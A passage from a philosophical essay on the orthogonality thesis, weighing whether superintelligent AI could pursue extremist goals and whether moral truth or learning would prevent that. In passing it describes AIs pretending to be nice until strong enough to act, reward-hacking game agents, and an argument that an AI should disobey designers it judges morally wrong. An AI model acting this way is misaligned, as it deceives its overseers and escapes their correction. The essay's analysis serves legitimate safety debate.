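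Armstrong is more cautious about what people could build, and says that his arguments make this part of the thesis more likely without proving it. If an AI had an explicit utility function, a programmer could easily replace that function with another. Neural networks and people have no such explicit function, so he turns to the range of goals that humans have had, including those of saints, serial killers and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. If we can build an AI of human ability at all, he argues, we could give it any goal that even one human has ever had, however extreme. The simplest way would be whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique for copying a person's brain into a computer, since a faithful copy of a committed Nazi would also be a committed Nazi.

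Armstrong also suggests ways to build AIs with goals beyond those humans have. People will do almost anything at gunpoint, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. An engineer could put the gunman and the victim into one program, in which a simple part measures progress toward some goal and threatens to erase a cleverer part whose own goal is to survive. The program as a whole would then pursue the first goal. Armstrong compares this with employment, and notes that people have organised the logistics of genocides for a salary. Another of his designs is an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart somebody else's plans, and which would go on ruining its enemy's country after the enemy was dead.

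Superintelligence is the hardest case because developers might reach it only through a long process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, that might not preserve the goal they started with. Armstrong considers whether every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. That would have to happen even if the designers foresaw it and tried everything they knew to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

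His best argument here concerns oracles, superintelligent systems that do nothing except answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connected an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal was to destroy a people. The weaker AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the most harmful one. Together they would make a superintelligent extremist, so anyone who thinks a superintelligent extremist is impossible must also think oracles are impossible.

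A determined opponent of the orthogonality thesis could reply that superintelligence always brings good values, so an oracle would recognize what its questioner was planning and refuse to help, or lie. Armstrong answers that every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, whatever its goals, and it would be odd if this skill worked only for agents with good goals. This makes the opponent's position less plausible but doesn't refute it.

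### The paid worker and the enthusiast

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explains mathematics and AI, offers a simpler argument. Suppose aliens credibly promise us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would need to estimate how many paperclips each possible plan would produce and search for one that produces a lot. These are factual questions, and the answers don't depend on why we are asking. So there could also be an agent that reaches the same answers and acts on them without payment, because it wants paperclips.

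The argument applies equally to massacres. In a war game, a staff officer may have to play the enemy and work out how to kill as many people as possible in her own capital. She can do this well while hoping nobody ever tries it. Another mind could do the same planning because it wanted the people dead.

Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, there is a possible agent design for every goal that is not itself impossible to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. In the strong form, the agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. For example, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as one that does it for money. The strong form would be false if the first agent had to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this made it a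 worse thinker than the second.

Some people object that the argument proves too much. If there are so many possible minds that some want only paperclips, then some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody expects those minds to be good engineers. The reply is that bad arithmetic interferes with nearly everything an agent might try, while a strange final goal need not interfere with anything. Extremist creeds usually contain both false beliefs and strange goals. Rejecting relativity as "Jewish physics" made the physicists Lenard and Stark worse at science, but wanting one race to rule the others would not have done so by itself.

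Not all researchers are so confident of the strong form. According to Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the idea that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful system, and that these might not include goals friendly to humans. A commenter on the article called Paul, apparently Christiano, calls 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high. He suggests that systems whose only goal is to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because other systems would have to spend effort keeping their internal processes in line. But he doubts that a small disadvantage would matter much. If two projects race to take over the world, and chance typically changes each one's productivity by a factor of two, a project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. By that estimate, an extremist AI would remain a serious danger even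 if its values made it slightly less efficient.

### Possible, buildable and uncorrelated

People use "orthogonality thesis" for three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a mind could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. A stronger claim is that developers could build a mind with one goal about as easily as a mind with another. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, so we could infer nothing about what an AI wants from how intelligent it is.

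Jockeys illustrate the difference. A six-foot-six champion jockey is possible but would be much harder to train than one of the usual size, and a list of past champions would show a very strong relation between height and success.

Bostrom, Armstrong and Arbital give good arguments that such minds are possible. Arbital's strong form concerns how well the paperclip enthusiast would think once it existed, not how easily people could build it. Bostrom denies that his thesis makes it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we like, and he expects that an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. None of them presents evidence that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the AIs that people will make.

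Critics accuse some writers on AI risk of sliding from the weakest claim to the strongest. In a typical exchange, someone doubts that a superintelligence would be hostile and is told that intelligence and goals are orthogonal. She concludes that its goals will be more or less random. Since most random goals would be incompatible with human survival, disaster then seems almost certain, although nobody has offered any evidence about which goals are likely. A commenter on the Arbital article similarly thinks that the thesis is true but useless on one reading and useful but implausible on another, and that people who rely on it may not notice when they switch between the two.

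The charge is fair against anyone who argues like this. The word "orthogonal" encourages the mistake, because statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables. Bostrom's graph doesn't support that reading, since variables plotted on axes at right angles can still be correlated, as people's height and weight are. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, meaning that it rules out very few of them, but many readers will take him to mean that it makes none of them more likely than the rest.

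The arguments also make it very plausible that a superintelligence could share an extremist's goal, such as destroying a particular people, but they don't show how likely this is. Two readers could fully accept Bostrom's thesis and still disagree completely about the danger. One might think that nobody capable of building such a machine would ever want to, while the other expects a fanatical government to build one within a generation.

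### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but reject the argument that people usually build on it. The argument, as they present it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk that could end in human extinction.

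Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. We expect a superintelligence to escape our control because we imagine it with all of our own abilities, only much stronger. They call this general intelligence. But they find the claim that intelligence can go with any goal plausible only if "intelligence" has Bostrom's narrow, instrumental sense. Besides finding means to their goals, people can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and they sometimes give it up. A superintelligence that surpassed us at everything should be better at this too, so we cannot assume it would keep its original goal.

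Müller and Cannon doubt that a purely instrumental superintelligence would be a serious threat. A chess program, however well it plays, has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, that people could cut off the supply and that it could stop them. That requires an ability to step back from the task, as a general does when she gives up one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could step back that far would never wonder whether winning mattered. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could work out that killing all humans would help it win, but could not arrive at the thought that some things are more important than Go.

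Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could consider both thoughts. But being able to consider a claim is different from coming to believe it. For example, a more intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it's true. If the Go program measures value purely in games won, it will consider the claim that killing everyone is bad even when doing so doesn't reduce the number of games it wins, and judge the claim false.

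Häggström makes a similar argument about reflection. An AI that asks whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips needs some standard of "better". Its current standard is the number of paperclips, so it will normally keep its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the paperclip maker switches to protecting ecosystems, and promises a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then rewrite its goal, because that would lead to more paperclips.

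He also says that defeating his reply would require objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and, once it knew them, would be compelled to obey. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds.

Häggström is right about stepping back. Anyone making paperclips for the aliens would have to think about electricity, rivals and the police, but could do so without asking whether paperclips were worth having. A wider view is useful for almost any goal, so an AI can take one without being about to change its goal. An extremist AI could study every argument against its cause as a good propagandist does, to learn which ones were winning people over and how to answer them.

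Häggström's reply is weaker where it assumes an AI with a single, clear final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why the paperclip maker could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until something worthier came along. That is true by definition, so it doesn't show which kind of AI developers will produce, and Häggström admits that his position is somewhat circular. People often have conflicting aims and no settled ranking of them. The same might be true of an AI that learned from human writing, and then Müller and Cannon could be right that reflection would change its goals.

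Reflection might not change an AI's goals for the better, though. Müller and Cannon note that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, although they do not advocate it. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed it or used it badly. That is a large concession about extremists, because a fanatic who wants an obedient weapon has no use for an AI that reflects on its goals.

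### Strange goals or human hatreds?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the thesis doesn't settle how likely an AI is to have any particular goal. In *Orthogonality: AIs Can Have (Almost) Any Goal*, a page from the supplement to their book, they write that it has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with one goal or another. They hold separately that present training methods favour goals that are "complex, weird, and unintended".

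Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, but it did not make us want descendants above everything else. It gave us a taste for sugar and a sense of humour, and we went on to invent contraception. They imagine birdlike aliens who evolved to be deeply convinced that a proper nest contains a prime number of stones, such as thirteen. One of the birds thinks love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species, but she is less hopeful about an intelligent machine, because the process that makes it is so unlike evolution.

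In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call human values "a contingent fact of our biology and ancestry". They are discussing fun, but the same reasoning applies to racial hatred. Hatred of outsiders seems to draw on loyalty, fear and resentment, which evolved in animals that lived in groups. Bostrom lists loyalty to an in-group and resentment of free-riders among the motives that an intelligent social species might have but an AI need not have. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target for training to hit. Hating one particular people for its religion or ancestry looks like a narrow target too. If they are right, an AI that killed us would probably do it for a purpose unrelated to who we were.

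Part of this view's appeal comes from counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives their general pattern. A superintelligence will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of those goals are compatible with our survival. So unless we have a good reason to think that training will produce a compatible goal, we should expect it not to.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their immediate target is a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely act on its own. They reply with the example of a neural network trained to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only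 992 of the pairs. The number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008, which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways get nearly every new sum wrong. If training picked one of them at random, networks would not learn to add, but they do.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to favour one. It works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, we could give any event a 50 per cent chance by counting only two possibilities, that it happens and that it doesn't. To predict what a network will learn, we have to know which outcomes training makes more likely.

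They also reject the picture of an AI as a reasoning engine with a separate slot for its goal. In their view, an AI's "goals" are a convenient way to describe patterns in its behaviour, and it learns those patterns from its training data.

The addition example shows that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training will produce, but not that training gives an AI the goals its developers intended. Researchers can test a network on sums it has never seen, but they can't safely test how an AI would behave once it was more powerful than they are. Until then, a good AI and a bad one might behave identically. Belrose and Pope could fairly ask for evidence that identical behavior is likely. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, objecting that their prediction of alien preferences is not rooted in evidence.

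Someone who expects a superintelligence to be unfriendly because friendly goals are rare should think it even less likely to be a Nazi, because Nazi goals are rare too. That reassurance disappears if Belrose and Pope are right. On their account, a model that learns from examples of people pursuing a goal will tend to pursue something similar. Some of the people in the data may be fanatics, so although Belrose and Pope are optimistic about AI, their view makes it easier for a machine to pick up a human hatred than if its goals were bound to be alien.

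### How to predict an AI's aims

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence can be predictable even if his thesis is true, and he suggests three ways to work out what one would do. One is to look for "convergent instrumental reasons", which almost any final goal would give an agent. Most goals would give an AI a reason to gather resources and to protect itself, since it can rarely achieve much once switched off. These reasons are little help in judging whether an AI is an extremist, because a fanatical AI and one calculating pi would both want more computers. But they do suggest how a fanatical AI would act while it was still weak. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximiser could see the advantage of pretending to be nice for now, and so could an AI that wanted to destroy a people.

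We can also predict an AI's goal from its designers' goals, even before they have built it, if they are competent enough to give it a stable goal of their choosing. In that case, the chance of an extremist superintelligence depends largely on whether extremists will ever be able to build one. If designers are not that competent, knowing their intentions helps us much less. For example, a sect might train a model on years of sermons and end up with one whose goal is entirely different from the sect's.

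The remaining way is inheritance, in which an AI that began as a copy of a human brain might keep some of that person's motives, even after engineers had made it far more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt those motives. Still, it would matter a great deal whether the brain had belonged to a nurse or to the commandant of a death camp. No one can copy a human brain yet, but language models inherit something from people more loosely, through what millions of them have written. Researchers can change that text, or the later training, and test whether a model starts to behave like the worst of the people who wrote it.

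## Whether knowing moral truths would change what a superintelligence wants

A superintelligence that had read everything people have written would know what they believe about right and wrong. If some of those beliefs are true and others false, it might also know which are which, and some philosophers think this would change what it wanted. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts moral truth among four challenges to the view that intelligence and final goals are independent. Applied to extremism, the argument runs:

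1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would know which ones.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is wrong is motivated not to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally, and would reject extremism.

Moral realism is the belief that there are moral truths, and motivational internalism is the belief that moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Häggström calls the whole combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and remarks that it would make ours a "beautifully benign world", where the laws of nature guarantee that anything intelligent enough will work for the good.

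Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the motivation is strong enough to outweigh the AI's other goals and the true morality condemns extremism. The second condition is easy to leave out because it seems too obvious to state.

### Are there moral truths?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) explains the appeal of moral realism by comparing morality with mathematics. A correct proof is correct whether a human, a machine or an extraterrestrial finds it. If moral truths are like that, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and AIs will agree about morality. She doesn't call this certain, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

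Realists also appeal to how obvious some moral claims seem. According to *Morality is Objective*, a defence of realism, some rival theories imply that "torture is wrong" is neither true nor false, which is hard to believe. Realists add that we seem to have reasons to care about some things even if we don't. For example, a man with no wish to avoid agony next year still seems to have a reason to avoid it. Accepting even one such reason means accepting most of what realists claim.

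People who reject realism can oppose extremists as fiercely as anyone. Häggström is sceptical of realism but says he debates ethical questions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral judgements express attitudes and is as certain as any realist that nobody should stamp on babies. But if Blackburn is right, a mind without our attitudes would not discover that stamping on babies is wrong by studying the universe.

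The argument also works only if moral truths apply to every kind of mind. A commenter on the forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* believes that morality is real but differs between species, because it is what being a social animal feels like from the inside. On this view, lions or naked mole rats with our intelligence would have a different morality, and an AI could know everything about human morality and correctly conclude that it applied only to humans.

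Most metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, favour moral realism. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, and *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the metaethicists' answers. Of the metaethicists, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned toward realism and 25.88 per cent toward anti-realism. They were more divided about motivation, with 41.18 per cent for internalism and 44.80 per cent for externalism, the view that a person can judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Among philosophers overall, PhilPapers found that support for internalism fell from about 39 to 37 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while support for externalism rose from about 37 to 41 per cent.

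These figures are compatible with anywhere from 6.5 to 41 per cent of metaethicists accepting both views. If the views were independent, about 27 per cent would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). Dung warns that they are probably not independent, since being a realist seems to make a philosopher more likely to be an externalist. If he is right, fewer than 27 per cent hold both views. He adds that the survey data do not capture such correlations, although Chalmers, replying to a reader of Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, said that the survey's website lists them.

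Realism and internalism are hard to combine. If moral judgements express attitudes, it is easy to see why they motivate people, but there may be no independent truth to discover. Realists hold that moral judgements describe facts, which explains how they can be true but makes it harder to see why learning a moral fact should make anybody want anything. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would have to be very strange, because merely knowing about them would move people to act, and he concluded that there are none. A realist can avoid the strangeness by accepting externalism, but then an AI could learn the moral truth and do nothing about it.

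### Would a superintelligence know them?

The forum post's argument for the second premise is that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, and moral facts, if they exist, are among the things they can have true beliefs about. More intelligent agents should therefore be less wrong about morality, just as they are about chemistry.

Realists can make a better case by returning to mathematics. An AI capable of taking over the world would need calculus. It would also know, without observation, that there cannot be a married bachelor. Nobody can observe mathematical truths, but minds that reason well enough discover them. A superintelligence would be far better at this than we are, so it would be odd if moral truths were the only ones it couldn't discover. In particular, it should be able to see that some aims, such as covering the planet with paperclips, are not worth having.

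The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because bad arithmetic would spoil nearly everything an AI tried to do, while a false moral view, like a strange final goal, might not. Two engineers who disagree about whether foreigners have rights can build equally good bridges, and each can hold a consistent set of opinions. Reasoning can remove the contradictions from a moral outlook, but there may be many consistent outlooks, and some of them may be vile. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a Caligula who values torture above everything and makes no error of logic. The values an AI reaches by reasoning could therefore depend on the values it started with.

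Realists answer that reasoning sometimes lets us grasp something new, as well as putting our existing beliefs in order. For example, a person who has never thought about the matter may realise that pain is equally bad whoever feels it. If people have this power of insight, a superintelligence might have more of it. But this does not rule out Bostrom's suggestion that moral insight may require a separate faculty. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of his work, points out that this suggestion is harder to refute than the claim that superintelligences would never acquire true moral beliefs.

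Another commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* accepts that intelligence may push an AI toward moral truth but thinks the push could be weak. An AI might reach moral truth at the limit of intelligence, but one just clever enough to overpower humanity could still be far from that limit. For people alive at the time, whether the AI reached moral truth before it could overpower them would matter more than whether it eventually did.

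### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The example is a useful test of whether intelligence would correct a foolish goal, because the man's indifference doesn't come from any ordinary mistake. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt much more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as anyone would.

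Most people who hear the story agree that something is wrong with him. Realists think that a sufficiently intelligent mind in his position would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and would start caring about pain on Tuesdays. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that wanted a racially pure homeland would see that ancestry doesn't affect whether a person's suffering matters.

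But the man already knows every fact about pain and calendars. Parfit used him to argue against the theory that being rational only means having consistent desires and pursuing them well, since he seems to count as rational under that theory. If Parfit was right, being rational also requires sensitivity to what is worth caring about, which a person could lack while reasoning perfectly about facts and how to achieve their goals.

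Bostrom's reply that the man need not be unintelligent therefore holds even if Parfit was right to call him irrational. Bostrom concentrates on skill at planning because we can use it to judge what a system could do to the world. A machine could fall short of Parfit's standard of rationality and still be very powerful.

Realists may object, much as Müller and Cannon do, that Bostrom has split a single ability in two. They see instrumental reasoning as one part of a general capacity to respond to reasons, so a superintelligence with only that part would be as peculiar as a physicist who understood everything except black holes. The objection has some force against anyone who assumes that instrumental reasoning will separate neatly from the rest of that capacity. But the man who ignores Tuesdays is a poor example for realists to use, because we can describe him in detail without finding any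 failure in the rest of his thinking.

His indifference to pain on future Tuesdays can lose him money. Suppose that on Monday a dentist offers, for £10, to replace his mildly uncomfortable Wednesday appointment with an agonising one on Tuesday. He accepts, because he minds Wednesday's discomfort but not Tuesday's agony. On Tuesday morning he begs to change back, and the dentist charges him £100. He now has his original appointment and £110 less. He could protect himself by planning carefully, perhaps by making it impossible to switch back on Tuesday, but his desires on the two days would still conflict. A fanatic who wants the same people dead every day has no such conflict for his intelligence to resolve.

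Realists might hope that experience would persuade an AI that argument had not. A machine that wanted only paperclips might, on first feeling pleasure, recognise that pleasure was worth having. People do sometimes overcome inherited instincts, such as disgust at harmless customs, by thinking about them, but they usually appeal to something else they care about, such as fairness. Even if the AI valued its own pleasure, to reject extremism it would also have to conclude that other people's pleasure and pain mattered, including those of the people it wanted to destroy. Parfit argued that the boundary between oneself and others matters less than we suppose, but that is a separate and much disputed claim.

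### Would knowing be enough?

Suppose a superintelligence discovered that genocide is wrong. *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* describes a simple version of internalism, on which a person who judges that it is wrong for her to do something must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. The claim allows no exceptions, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. Externalists think the motivation comes from elsewhere, for example from a desire to be a good person, which nearly everyone has but somebody might lack.

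The usual argument against internalism is that there could be an amoralist, someone who understands moral claims but is not motivated by them. We can picture a professor who writes excellent papers on the duty to help strangers and gives her friends sound moral advice. She agrees that she ought to help the man who has collapsed outside her office, but feels no inclination to do it. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real examples.

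Many internalists allow for such people by holding that moral judgement motivates only those who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This greatly weakens the argument about superintelligence, because we have no reason to expect an alien kind of mind to be psychologically normal. If the condition is practical rationality in Parfit's demanding sense, we first need to know whether a superintelligence would have it, which was the question about Tuesdays. And on many versions of internalism, a stronger desire can override the motivation, as it does for the whisky drinker.

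Dung grants the argument its most favourable assumption, that strong internalism is true without any further condition. He argues that it still fails, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what such judgements cause. Strong internalists accept that people like the professor exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to help. Some hold that she uses "ought" to report what other people call obligations. Others think she doesn't really understand moral words.

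Suppose, by comparison, that we call someone a fan of a football club only if she is pleased when it wins. Then every Arsenal fan is pleased when Arsenal win, but a statistician who knows the result of every match Arsenal have ever played may not be pleased about any of them. If he isn't, we won't call him a fan, however much he learns.

A superintelligence could be like the statistician. Dung imagines one that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine's moral judgements were not sincere, which Dung observes "is not comforting". An extremist superintelligence might likewise write the best essay ever written on the evil of genocide and then commit genocide, and it would not help the victims that the essay did not count as a real moral judgement.

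Dung's reply shows that the original argument seems to work only because it uses "know" in two senses. If knowing moral truths means being able to give the right answers about morality, a superintelligence would very plausibly know them but could be unmoved by them. If it means making judgements that motivate, then whoever knows them is motivated, but we can no longer assume that a superintelligence would know them merely because it was intelligent. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* similarly proposes that the whole dispute between internalists and externalists comes from an ambiguity between "thick" and "thin" belief. Roughly, a thin belief just represents something as true, while a thick one also involves some emotion or commitment.

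One reply to Dung seems to me better than the argument he attacks. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a cruel person misses something about the suffering in front of him, rather than seeing everything a kind person sees and not caring. If that is right, a mind that gave correct answers about genocide but felt nothing would not fully understand genocide, and a superintelligence is supposed to understand things. Dung would presumably answer that this gap, if it is one, has nothing to do with intelligence. The machine could still predict what its victims would feel, write movingly about it and pass any exam on the subject. It would still be a superintelligence, because the word only means that it exceeds us at nearly every cognitive task.

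The machine could also try to make itself care about moral truths. In a summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* for a philosophy newsletter, Dung argues that it would usually have no reason to, because a new goal would not serve its present one. Häggström made the same argument about the paperclip maker. Similarly, a player who wants his team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side.

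People do sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests comparing an AI's final goal to our basic drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The comparison doesn't quite work, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death. They may still have had the drive to eat, but a cause they had come to believe in outweighed it. Dung's stronger answer is that humans and AIs are very different, and that training may set an AI's goals in a way that its reasoning doesn't affect.

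Two papers from 2026 take other approaches to the gap between moral judgement and action. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) sets out three conditions for an AI to have ethics of its own, beyond the rules its designers gave it: it can derive moral principles for itself, it intends to do what they require, and it can criticise and revise them. Because Lu lists the intention separately from the reasoning, an AI could have one without the other. Lu doesn't think the language models of the time met any of the conditions.

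Sekatskaya is more hopeful about advanced AI, but she also separates recognising an obligation from acting on it. Anyone with free will can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and we blame people for wrongdoing because they could have done otherwise. She nonetheless concludes that if there are objective moral truths and an AI is a genuine agent, its values will conflict with ours only where ours are mistaken. This is hard to reconcile with her remarks about freedom, because if people can see what is right and do the opposite, a free AI could too.

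### If the moral truth is not what we expect

Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth and obeyed it, we might not like the result. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right thing to do is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If that were the true morality, a superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. It would take us apart to do this, because human brains are surely not that arrangement.

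Such an AI would hate nobody and might be morally perfect by that standard. But if extremist values include accepting the destruction of a group for the sake of a cause, the AI would have extremist values, because it would accept the destruction of everyone. Bostrom suggested letting almost all of the accessible universe become hedonium and keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for us. Häggström notes that we could insist on this compromise only if the argument partly failed, because we could not choose the values of a machine that had to obey the true morality.

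Hedonistic utilitarianism may well be false, and other moral theories strictly forbid killing people to create pleasure. But moral realism doesn't determine which theory is true. Even if realism is true, most people could be badly wrong about morality, as most once were about slavery. Many slaveholders in 1750 would have considered an AI fanatical if it demanded the immediate release of every slave. Sekatskaya concludes that an AI that found a conflict between its designers' values and the true ones would be morally obliged to disobey its designers. One commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* worries that if our moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us.

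Developers would find it very hard to tell a machine that had discovered a surprising moral truth from one that had made a mistake. They could not check its answer against their own moral beliefs, because the machine would be claiming to have corrected those beliefs. A machine with an extremist's goals would also have good reason to claim such a discovery. So even a developer who is sure that moral truths exist has reason to be careful about the values an AI starts with.

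Häggström thinks we should assign a probability to the argument being right. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would find and obey the moral truth, and that this truth would protect us, should reduce her estimate of the danger by a fifth. Most of the danger would remain. Häggström put the risk of an AI catastrophe that ends humanity within a hundred years at around 10 per cent, and did not think the possibility of moral truth was a reason to stop worrying.

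### What would count against orthogonality

Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that we can also ask how many different goals an AI could settle on as it changes its goals over time. Both sides have so far considered only the extremes, in which an AI could settle on almost any goal (if the orthogonality thesis is right) or only one (if every superintelligence must obey the true morality). There might instead be a limited number of stable goals, and which one an AI reached would depend on where it started. Developers would then need to know which of those goals were good and how to start an AI near a good one.

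Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an AI needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The argument from moral truth instead tries to show that an ability, moral knowledge, would produce a goal.

He also offers some evidence that abilities do not depend on particular goals. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. Almost any function will work, provided the rewards are not too rare, and the system may become very skilled even when the function is a bad description of what the designer wanted. Programs trained on video games have found ways to collect points without playing properly, such as moving in circles indefinitely, and greater skill did not lead them to play as their designers intended.

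This is good evidence that training can combine skill with a pointless objective in a narrow system, but it tells us less about a superintelligence. A program that circles for points has never had the chance to consider whether points matter, so its behaviour doesn't show what a more reflective system would do. Dung also uses a modest notion of a goal, in which a system has a goal if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour, and a general-purpose system might learn to want something other than its reward. He recognises that the argument might not extend to systems trained in other ways, and he leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce a system able to handle the full range of complicated real-world problems. If only some reward functions could, learning to be that capable would limit what an AI could want, whether or not there were any moral truths to find.

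## Whether learning and growing capability favour some values over others

Greater intelligence could make an AI more likely to have decent values without guaranteeing them. This view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is usually a claim about which minds could exist, not which ones training tends to produce. If becoming very capable usually made an AI kinder, a fanatical superintelligence would be possible but rare. Defenders of this view mostly attribute the push toward good values to the way minds learn and reason, so their argument doesn't require a superintelligence to discover moral truths.

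### Learning about the world and learning morality

The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that moral learning is part of learning in general. His abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* starts with foraging animals, which build models of their surroundings and of what they could do there. Those models contain evaluations as well as facts. A rat in a maze learns where a tunnel leads and how good the food at the end is. If animals learn both through one process, it would be strange for a creature to learn facts very well and values hardly at all.

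In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. A household robot would need much of this capacity to do its job, for example to notice that a child is frightened or that its owner said "fine" and meant the opposite. Railton suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to moral features may have a common root. If so, he writes, responsiveness to moral features would be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". He cites some evidence from people, including cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

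Dung again answers Railton that moral understanding need not bring moral motivation. This isn't quite enough, because the capacity Railton defines includes responding appropriately as well as detecting. An intelligent AI would act well if general intelligence required both, but it seems to require only detecting. A torturer, for example, has to know exactly how frightened his prisoner is, but responding appropriately to that fear would hinder him. Railton needs a reason to think that a mind can't learn to detect such things without also learning to respond to them appropriately, and there is little evidence for that.

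Good learning can also teach bad values. Greene (2017), replying to Railton's optimism about moral intuition, argues that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. He draws on the distinction between model-free learning, which records how well each action has turned out in the past, and model-based learning, which works out what an action will lead to. For example, the parents of a white girl in a segregated town might scold her whenever she sits next to a black classmate, and sitting there would soon feel wrong to her. Her model-free learning would have worked perfectly, because it recorded which actions bring a scolding. Model-based learning would let her think about the consequences of sitting there, but she would still need some values to judge them by.

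In the University of Oxford's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, Railton asked whether the methods that had taught machines to play strategic games and translate languages might also teach them to cooperate and identify moral issues. They might, but an AI that learned to cooperate inside a militia could learn to keep promises to its members and share supplies fairly with them without learning why it should treat the people the militia was shelling the same way.

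### Reasoning toward a coherent goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, looks for a source of ethics in the reasoning an AI would need to work out its own goal. An instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a simulated world. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

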